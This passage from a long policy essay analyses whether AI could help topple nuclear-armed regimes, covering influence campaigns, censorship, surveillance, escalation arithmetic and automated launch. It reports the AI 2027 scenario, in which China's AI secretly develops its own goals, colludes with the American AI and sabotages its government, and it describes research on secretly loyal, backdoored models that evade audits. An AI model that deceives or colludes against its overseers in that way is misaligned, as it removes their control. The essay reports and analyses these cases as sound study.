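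Another Iranian case resembled the experiments much more closely. Anthropic found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled opposition group, had copied an activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn their style, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic placed the operation at level two of the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from one to six.

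Most of the other documented campaigns targeted open societies. The table gives examples from Anthropic's report and three 2026 reports by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Campaign | Evidence of effect | Level |
|---|---|---|
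| Chinese attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | At most four views per YouTube video, mostly no response on X | Not rated |
| Chinese posts against American data centres and tariffs | Little or no response | 1 |
| A French firm's 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, mostly with little response | 2 |
| A Russian campaign for a fake think tank | Few views for most posts, 10,000–20,000 followers for its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
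| Pro-Russian articles under an invented name | Several African news sites published them | Low 4 |

AI made these campaigns cheaper to run but did not give them an audience. In one example from February's report, a Russian operator used a single prompt to write seven posts for X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

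These reports may understate what AI can do. The companies can report only the operators they catch on their own services, and successful operations are harder to notice. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it, and OpenAI found that China's wider programme runs Chinese models on its own computers. The Breakout Scale also measures how far material spreads in public, so a private conversation that changed an army officer's mind would hardly register, even though private conversations were very persuasive in the experiments.

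Counting contacts can overstate an operation's influence. The Hacker News (2025) described a commercial operation that used Claude to run 100 fake personas, which engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That count does not show whether the personas persuaded anyone.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state, show how ambitious such programmes have become. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made hundreds of pages public in 2025. The documents describe a system that collects data on individuals, writes messages to suit them and posts through realistic false accounts. GoLaxy had gathered information on more than 100 members of the US Congress and had worked on Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied running such campaigns. The documents may exaggerate, as sales material tends to, and Taiwan still elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most wanted to lose,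 in January 2024.

Some researchers expect the next step to be "swarms", large numbers of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and coordinate with little human help. A group that included the psychologist Jonas Kunst and the journalist Maria Ressa warned about them in Science in January 2026. A swarm could join a community, learn what its members respond to and create a false impression that most of them agree. The danger is plausible because every component exists, but the warning is a forecast. Swarms also need online communities they can join, and a closed state offers far fewer of these than X does.

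Western governments have run covert campaigns against nuclear-armed regimes too. Reuters reported in 2024 that President Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to spread damaging stories about Xi's government. Reuters could not establish what effect this had, but China's nuclear weapons evidently did not deter the attempt.

### How closed states keep outsiders away

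China's national filter, the Great Firewall, blocks most large foreign platforms and scans for the software people use to get around it. Chinese platforms have to check users' identities, so a foreign agency cannot easily open a thousand accounts. The platforms also censor what people write, increasingly with AI.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) gives an example from September 2025, when a microphone caught Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. One user joked about immortality in a private WeChat message to a colleague. The message disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

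Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that automated censorship undermines itself. People who fear punishment stop writing openly and use puns or code words, so the software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Human censors still have to judge the unclear cases. Newer models may work better because they learn from text written all over the world, but people outside China rarely use the same code words.

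The Chinese government can also use AI to persuade. Its rules require public chatbots to follow official values, so a student who asks a Chinese chatbot about the Tiananmen massacre will get a refusal or the party's version. If conversation with AI is as persuasive as the British experiments suggest, the regime gains more than its foreign enemies do, because only the regime can reach almost everyone in China.

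Russia had a much more open internet and has been closing it quickly. In August 2025 it began blocking voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. From September, new phones had to come with MAX, a messenger from the state-controlled company VK that can share users' data with the authorities. In February 2026 Russia blocked WhatsApp, which had about 100 million users there, and began slowing Telegram.

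Since May 2025 the Russian authorities have also repeatedly switched off mobile internet, sometimes across whole regions and sometimes leaving only approved sites available. They say this is to stop Ukrainian drones from using the phone network to navigate, which is probably a real reason, since the drones do serious damage. But the shutdowns have given officials a lot of practice in cutting people off, and they could do the same during a protest.

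North Korea barely needs AI to keep foreign influence out. Almost nobody there has access to the global internet, and ordinary phones connect only to a domestic network. A North Korean phone that the BBC examined in 2025 secretly took a screenshot every five minutes. Under a 2020 law, people can get years of hard labour for watching South Korean television and the death penalty for distributing it. Smugglers have brought in films on memory sticks and could in principle bring in a small AI model the same way, but North Korean phones block files that lack official approval. The tens of thousands of North Koreans who work abroad are easier to reach, though minders watch them closely.

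### What does control cost the regime?

Censorship and surveillance are expensive. A Taiwanese institute cited by Law estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. AI may lower these costs. Anthropic reported that a Chinese unit monitoring religious affairs, which once needed many teams of analysts, now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

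Mistakes in predicting dissent are harder to eliminate. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that every prediction system needs a cut-off, and that the police will harass innocent people and make new enemies if it is too low, or miss real opponents if it is too high.

Because real opponents are rare, most alarms are false. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99% accurate, then in a city of a million people it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. Only about 1% of the people it flags are real threats.

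Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A second, independent check that is also 99% accurate would leave the police with about 98 threats and 100 innocent people. But two checks are rarely independent. Both may rely on the same phone records, and careful opponents will leave their phones at home. An AI system that investigates each alarm properly would still help the police a great deal, and Anthropic's example suggests that China is already moving toward such a system.

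Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe a cycle in which a regime tightens control until people rebel, then suddenly loosens it. Their main example is China's health code, a phone app that decided who could travel during the pandemic. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. That November, protests against lockdowns spread to many cities, and some people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government dropped most restrictions, while the police detained some protesters.

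The episode shows that strict control can produce the unrest it is supposed to prevent. It is weaker evidence that such cycles endanger the regime, because the retreat worked and Xi stayed in power. The government also had other reasons to retreat, including a weak economy and a variant of the virus that lockdowns could no longer contain.

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) argues that Chinese security officials feel confident about controlling the internet but still struggle to prevent large crowds. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, about 65 km away, to eat dumplings. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but the students weren't protesting, so the software had no dissent to detect, and the size of the crowd still shocked officials.

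Suddenly blocking a popular service can also hurt the government that does it. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users got software to get around the filter and then used it to visit other banned sites. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts concluded that the block had increased access to censored information. Russia risks the same effect on a larger scale, because WhatsApp and Telegram were part of everyday life. Russian soldiers relied on Telegram, and the governor of Belgorod, a border region under regular attack, worried that slowing it down would delay warnings to residents. The research site Top10VPN estimated that internet shutdowns cost Russia about $12 billion in 2025.

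These costs explain why regimes do not keep their networks shut all the time. But a regime can bear the costs for a few weeks, which may be long enough to survive a crisis. During Iran's uprising of January 2026, the government cut the country off from the internet while its forces fired on the crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, while the government admitted to about 3,000. They treat the uprising as a failure of AI surveillance, which had not kept people at home. The uprising also shows that a regime without nuclear weapons can lose control of opinion and still keep power by force.

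### From a changed mind to a protest

A foreign campaign loses people at every stage. Suppose it gets messages to 10 million people in a closed state, one in 50 replies, and half of those who reply stay for a proper conversation. The campaign would then have conversations with 100,000 people, whereas Western radio reached 25 million people in the Soviet Union on an average day in 1989. If we simplify by treating the 12.9-point shift in the British experiment as 12.9% of people changing their minds, and the effect fades as it did there, the campaign would have 12,900 converts at first and 1,900 some months later.

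An AI that was twice as persuasive would leave 3,800. A regime that blocked 90% of the messages would cut that to 380. The reach figures are invented, but they illustrate why it is easier for a censor to reduce reach than for an AI to make up for it by being more persuasive. Persuasiveness probably cannot rise tenfold from its current level, since the scale has only 100 points, while a government can cut reach tenfold by blocking a single app.

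The number of converts is also a poor predictor of protest. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, one will join if one other person is rioting, one will join if two others are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion now needs two, only the first person riots. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so even an excellent measure of persuasion could not distinguish them.

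A small push could therefore have a large effect at the right moment, and a swarm might try to provide it by pretending that thousands of people are already in the street. But anyone who goes to look will find the street empty. Even accurate information about turnout can discourage people from joining. Before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students that more of their classmates planned to attend than they had thought. Those students became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought the march could do without them. People might behave differently when a larger crowd also reduces the risk of arrest.

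Present evidence suggests that AI helps censors more than it helps foreign persuaders in China and North Korea, where the state already controls the network. The balance is less clear in Russia, because its controls are new and many people know how to get around them. A foreign campaign is most likely to succeed when a regime has just done something that people urgently want to know about, as after Chernobyl, and has not yet cut internet access.

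Defection can threaten a regime with far fewer people than protest can, because a few dozen officers can be enough for a coup. The CIA openly tried to recruit insiders in May 2025 with two Mandarin videos in which fictional Chinese officials, worried about purges, decide to contact the agency. An AI could answer such an official's doubts at any hour in fluent Mandarin. But the official would have to believe that the AI really belonged to the CIA, and Chinese counter-intelligence could build an equally fluent imitation.

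## Could a state with a large AI lead topple a nuclear-armed regime without nuclear use?

An AI lead is a large advantage over rivals in having and using the most capable AI systems. A state with a modest lead has models some months ahead of its rival's, but the rival still has good models for censorship, police work and advice. A state with an extreme lead has systems that outperform the best people at persuasion, planning and engineering, and its rival has nothing close. Such a state might even destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest, as Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), but that attack would itself use nuclear weapons.

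### The sceptical case

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that even a very large AI lead would let one state dominate another that can still retaliate. They argue on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rulers defending their own hold on power have more resolve than the state trying to coerce them. This limits how far coercion can go, and threatening the regime's survival exceeds that limit. Getting richer doesn't raise the limit much, because a rich country has at least as much to lose from a nuclear strike as a poor one.

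Winter-Levy's best example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. If a thousandfold advantage has given them so little leverage, the extra growth from AI may not add much more. Winter-Levy also thinks the poor record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states is likely to continue.

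Almost all of that record concerns coercing rulers rather than replacing them. Coercion requires the ruler to give in, but he can be replaced without his agreement if enough soldiers, police and officials stop obeying. Kim Jong Un's refusal to trade away his weapons is therefore weak evidence about whether his generals would stay loyal to him. As far as the public record shows, the United States has also never used anything close to its full economic power to remove him.

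The record of attempts to replace governments is not encouraging either. Only three of the 23 offensive operations on Lindsey O'Rourke's list of Cold War attempts succeeded, and none of the three removed the government of a nuclear-armed state. Trying to replace a government also threatens its rulers' hold on power, which is what they care about most.

Winter-Levy adds that the United States had overwhelming technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Afghanistan better illustrates how hard it is to govern a country than how hard it is to remove a regime. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, then failed over the next twenty years to keep them out. But the initial victory involved bombers and special forces, which a nuclear-armed regime would probably not face.

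### Small steps, growth and persuasion

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the opposing case with a strategy it calls "escalation management". A state with a massive lead would build up its leverage and then use it for one limited demand at a time. In the essay's example, the United States pushes for Taiwan's independence. It could build a conventional force that China had no hope of matching, and use propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in a humiliating defeat. Deniable attacks could meanwhile slow China's industry and military research, widening the lead and making the next demand easier.

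A campaign of small steps is safe only if the risk of each step is tiny. If a campaign has 50 steps and each carries a 0.5% chance of a nuclear response, the chance of at least one such response is about 22%. At 0.05% per step, it is about 2.5%, which is still a large risk to take to topple another country's government.

The essay acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict when a demand stops being safe, because the decision to escalate depends on domestic politics, fear for the regime and personal honour. A leader might absorb years of pressure and then react violently to something minor. The AI would therefore have to hide the attacks and also predict or manipulate the leader's decisions. The essay predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on an unassisted person but, more tentatively, that rulers with their own AI advisers would resist it.

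The essay's verdicts differ by target:

- **China:** probably not. It has its own AI industry, so it could protect its leaders from persuasion, automate its factories and improve its nuclear forces in time.
- **Russia:** more vulnerable. It has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it could become economically irrelevant and then collapse politically, unless a country such as China supplied it with models and computing power.
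- **Smaller nuclear powers:** easiest. They have fewer weapons and depend more on others, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food.

The economic part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a poor regime can survive for a very long time if it pays its police. South Korea outgrew North Korea decades ago, and the Kim family is still in power. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States throughout the Cold War, and it fell only after its own leader loosened the controls.

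The essay also predicts that the weaker nuclear states could become vassals. A country that became a vassal would lose its independence, but its rulers might stay in power. A dictator who obeys a foreign government on trade and borders may get money and protection in return. China has more leverage over North Korea than any other country does, and has used it mainly to keep the regime in power. An AI lead could let one state control another's foreign policy without toppling its regime.

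### The coup in "AI 2027"

The most detailed account of a nuclear-armed regime falling to AI is a fictional scenario, AI 2027, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, then pulls slightly ahead of China again. In February 2028 the American system offers the president several strategies, including racing until the United States can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". The system warns that China might notice and go to war, possibly nuclear war, but the president chooses to race.

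China and the United States avoid war because their AIs make a deal. China's system has secretly developed its own goals and does not care about China. In July 2028 it approaches the American system, which agrees to give it a share of the resources in space. China's system would let the Americans replace China's government in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources. The White House knows about this secret deal, but Beijing does not. The AIs also negotiate a public peace treaty, under which both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI.

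In one scenario, large pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government tries to suppress them and finds that its own AI is sabotaging the effort. The protests lead to a bloodless coup, aided by drones, and then to elections.

The plot depends much less on the size of the American lead than on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, and on the regime having trusted it with the army and the government. In February 2028 the American system speeds up AI research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold. The Communist Party falls because its AI changes sides. If China's AI had been loyal, a lead of that size would have given the Americans no obvious way to topple the regime.

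The description of the coup never mentions China's nuclear weapons. Presumably the AIs could stop anyone from launching them, but that assumes no officer could fire a missile without relying on a computer. The paper presents the scenario as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and says this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The scenario helps show what would have to go right for such a coup to succeed, but it isn't evidence that any of those things would happen.

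### Secret loyalties

A foreign government might deliberately turn a rival's AI to its own side. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately made it serve a particular person or government without telling its users. A crude version takes a fixed action in response to a fixed trigger. The most dangerous kind would be active all the time and choose when and how to act, as a human spy does.

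*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into freely downloadable models, and that these models can pass audits that examine only their answers. It also mentions a commercial model that looked up one individual's opinions before answering some political questions. Both are far from a system that could help overthrow a government.

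A state could try to topple a nuclear-armed regime by tampering with the regime's AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates nation states as very capable of such tampering, through network intrusion, recruited insiders or compromised suppliers. It lists diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions for a state that gets caught. Those are plausible if the target is a company's chatbot, but a regime that found its army's AI was loyal to a foreign state might respond much more violently, especially if the system had any connection to its nuclear forces.

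The target would be looking for such tampering. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that military technical teams have a strong motive to keep foreign loyalties out of critical systems. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that auditors may miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's, as the target's would be if its rival had an extreme lead.

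Rulers will be tempted to automate anyway. As Forethought notes, even dictators today depend on people who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 the special forces outside the Russian parliament held back, which robots loyal to one man would not have done. An automated army would remove this weakness, which has ended many regimes, but one hidden flaw in a shared model could affect the whole army at once, whereas a foreign intelligence service has to win over human officers one at a time.

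### What would success require?

Superintelligence aside, a foreign-backed overthrow would be most likely to avoid nuclear use if (1) the leader noticed the danger late or blamed it on domestic causes, (2) insiders defected, (3) the nuclear weapons stayed in responsible hands throughout, and (4) the leader had a way out better than a last stand. The table compares three leaders of nuclear-armed states who lost power.

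| Leader | Cause as the leader saw it | Insiders | Weapons | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail Gorbachev, 1991 | Domestic rivals | Defected in large numbers | Stayed secure, after three uncertain days | Pension and country house |
| Nawaz Sharif, 1999 | The army, which acted within hours | The army turned on him | Army kept control | Prison, then exile |
| F. W. de Klerk, 1994 | Mainly domestic revolt and isolation | Mostly stayed with him | Already dismantled | Became a deputy president |

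No foreign government ran the final transfer of power in any of these cases. They show that a nuclear-armed ruler can fall without using the weapons, but they are poor evidence about whether a ruler fighting a foreign plot would use them.

AI could help most with the first condition. A slow campaign with a well-hidden sponsor might look like ordinary discontent, and many of the Poles who used the CIA's money in the 1980s did not know where it came from. But the rulers of Russia and China tend to blame foreigners even for protests that are clearly home-grown, so hiding the sponsor may not help much. Investigators have also exposed many AI-powered influence operations within months.

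Defection was widespread in the Soviet Union because defectors benefited from it. A state with a large AI lead could offer defectors a great deal, and its AI might be good at working out who was unhappy. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out, so a coup need not involve many defectors. Winning their trust would be harder, because an officer who receives such an offer may suspect a police trap.

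The third condition conflicts with the second. The sponsor wants officers to stop obeying orders so that the regime falls, but it also wants the officers guarding the warheads to carry on as usual and accept the new government smoothly. The Soviet Union came close to this, if the commanders of its nuclear forces really did agree among themselves to ignore the coup plotters. Those commanders were a few senior officers who knew one another. It is hard to see how a foreign AI could arrange such an agreement, and trying to contact those officers would be the part of the campaign most likely to cause panic.

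A leader will accept exile only if he believes the promise of safety. In 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, to Hawaii as his regime collapsed, but he was an old ally. Kim Jong Un has seen Gaddafi and Ali Khamenei killed and Nicolás Maduro captured, and would have good reason to distrust an American offer. A better negotiator, human or AI, can't do much about that. The offer would also reveal that a foreign government is involved, which undermines the first condition. A neutral country could make the offer instead, if one were willing to take in the leader.

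If each of the four conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The actual chance of success could be lower, because meeting one condition can make another harder to meet, or higher, because a campaign may not need all four. Sharif, for example, had no safe exit, but this created no nuclear danger because the generals who arrested him already controlled the weapons.

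### When the leader sees a foreign hand

The earlier model of when nuclear action is worthwhile for a leader helps identify the greatest danger. For the same leader as before, losing power and suffering nuclear retaliation each count as a loss of 100, and a strike has a 50% chance of bringing retaliation. Suppose this leader has an 80% chance of losing power (q = 0.8).

As before, striking is the better choice if it would otherwise have an even chance of ending the threat (s = 0.5), because the expected loss is 70 from striking and 80 from doing nothing. If a strike cannot end the threat (s = 0), the expected loss from striking is 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, so doing nothing is better. The regime is in equal danger in both cases, so the choice depends on whether the leader thinks the threat comes from someone abroad who can be made to stop.

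With these numbers, striking is the better choice if s is above 25%. The leader estimates s by multiplying the chance that a foreign government is behind the unrest by the chance that, if so, a strike would make that government call it off and the unrest would then end. If the second chance is 50%, a leader who is 40% sure of a foreign sponsor has an s of 20% and should not strike, while one who is 90% sure has an s of 45% and should.

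For Gorbachev and the men who tried to replace him, s was much closer to 0, because nobody abroad could have sent the crowds in Moscow home. An AI campaign would be different because an identifiable foreign state would be running it. If the regime's leader discovered the campaign early, q would still be low and a strike would make no sense. If the leader discovered it when the regime was already close to falling, both q and s would be high. A well-hidden campaign is therefore safe for most of its duration and most dangerous if it is discovered just as it is succeeding.

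Nuclear weapons would be unlikely to deter a rival from trying to topple the regime, since the early steps carry little risk. They would protect the regime most near the end, when the growing danger could make the rival stop or slow down, limiting the scale of the attempt.

A leader would probably try a nuclear alert before a strike. Suppose an alert carries a 2% risk of retaliation and q, the chance that the leader falls without one, is 0.8. The alert then improves the leader's chances if it is more than about 0.5% likely to make the sponsor back off, so a desperate leader has almost no reason not to try one. Alerts are also risky in themselves, because crews handle live weapons and warning officers expect an attack.

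A regime can mistakenly believe that a foreign sponsor is behind unrest. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, revives an old worry that a third party could deliberately push two nuclear powers into a war. A government or group that wanted to harm the United States could do this by forging evidence that Washington was behind protests in Moscow, and a Kremlin that already suspected this would be easy to convince.

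### AI advisers and foreign suppliers

The obvious defence against a persuasive foreign AI is a domestic one. An AI adviser that could recognise manipulation, explain it and check the facts would make the ruler harder to fool, and the ruler would have more reason to trust it than a stranger's messages. It could also calm a ruler who wrongly blamed foreigners for a food riot. But this only works if the ruler wants to hear the truth and officials dare to build an adviser that provides it. Chinese chatbots have to follow official values, and a model trained that way may well attribute every protest to a foreign sponsor.

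An accurate adviser could also raise the nuclear danger. If a foreign campaign exists, the adviser will help prove it, which raises s.

AI advisers might recommend escalation, too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In one game about regime survival, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns while it was losing, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on military targets on the last turn. The game simulated accidents by sometimes making a move more extreme than the player had chosen, and this turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had expected only a conventional attack. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concession options.

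The models Payne tested are no longer the latest, and the games had to have a winner, which could have encouraged aggression. A real AI adviser would also leave the decision to a person. But GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and always did in games with a time limit, and a ruler about to be overthrown also faces a deadline.

States without good models could get them from someone else. China could supply Russia with AI for its censors, police and leaders, and would have reason to, because it would not want a pro-Western government in Moscow. This could reduce an extreme American lead over Russia to a modest one fairly quickly. Russia would then depend on China, which could threaten to switch off the service, and Russian experts might be unable to tell whether a Chinese model had been secretly trained to serve Beijing. Putin might still accept this, because Beijing has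 little interest in removing him.

### Automatic launch

A regime that fears losing control of its nuclear forces could arrange for them to fire without its order. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Russia reportedly still has it, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former American official and a colleague discuss why Russia needs such a system more than the United States does.

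Automation can make a nuclear threat easier to believe, since nobody has to go through with a suicidal decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) supports this with survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, but the respondents considered a military crisis. Automating a response to an uprising is much harder, because an uprising produces no flash or shock wave for a sensor to detect, and no machine can reliably distinguish a foreign plot from a domestic one.

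One way around this is a system that launches unless somebody cancels the launch at regular intervals, which Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. If only the ruler had the code, arresting the ruler would set off a nuclear war. That would frighten foreign sponsors and domestic plotters, so it might protect the ruler better than any existing arsenal. But a heart attack or a lost code could also trigger a launch and destroy the country. A system with a 1% chance of firing by mistake each year would have about an 18% chance of doing so within twenty years. The engineers and officers who had to build it would have strong reasons to sabotage it.

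Less extreme measures carry a similar but smaller risk. A government that feared assassination could let more officers authorise a launch, and Winter-Levy warns that this makes accidents more likely. Driving mobile launchers faster to keep them hidden does too. Such a government might take these steps as soon as it believed a rival had a dangerous lead, well before anyone tried to overthrow it.

The United States and China have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's position is more ambiguous. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that there are no agreed definitions of human control and no way to hold a government to its promise. A ruler about to fall would be especially unlikely to keep such a promise.

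### Sabotage before the lead grows

A threatened state could instead attack the leader's AI projects early. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the best-known version of this argument, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival gets superintelligence first, and to stop the rival by launching cyberattacks on its data centres or, if necessary, bombing them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that some governments might risk nuclear war to avoid such a threat to their sovereignty.

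Pimpale argues that sabotaging the leader's AI program works only early, because a state with a large lead has already trained the systems that matter. But early on, the threat to the regime is distant and uncertain, and bombing a data centre in Texas could start the war that the regime wants to avoid. The Modern War Institute adds that rivals may not know when to act. An AI breakthrough would not release anything like the radioactive dust that let American aircraft detect the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

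The state that is behind in AI may also be worse at sabotage. In the scenario "AI 2027", the United States and China attack each other's AI projects, but American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%, which helps widen the gap.

Cyberattacks of this kind could cause a nuclear accident even if nobody meant to threaten the regime. A state that found intruders in its military networks might not be able to tell whether they were spying, slowing its research or preparing to disable its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the opposite danger, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems.

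### How large would the lead have to be?

A modest AI lead probably would not bring down a stable regime. It would improve a campaign's messages and choice of targets, but the regime would have its own AI and would still control the network, the police and the weapons. A modest lead might be enough to bring down a regime already close to collapse, though it would be hard to prove that the lead was decisive.

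How quickly a state gains an extreme AI lead may matter as much as the size of the lead. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If a state went from a modest lead to an extreme one within months, rivals might have no time to buy foreign models, retrain their counter-intelligence services or secure their networks. But the leading state would be slow too, since governments usually take years to absorb new technology. It would also have to trust an untested plan for overthrowing a government that could destroy its cities. A president might reasonably refuse, even if the AI's estimated chance of success were 95%.

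Nobody can rule out that a superintelligent system would find a way to meet all four conditions. The target's own use of AI might then matter more than its wealth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as the hardest nuclear state to bring down and the small ones as the easiest. That order makes sense if the main weapon is economic growth, but it could reverse if the main weapon is a hidden loyalty in the target's AI systems. China is likely to automate much of its army and police, whereas a North Korean guard with a rifle and a paper logbook uses no software that anyone could corrupt.
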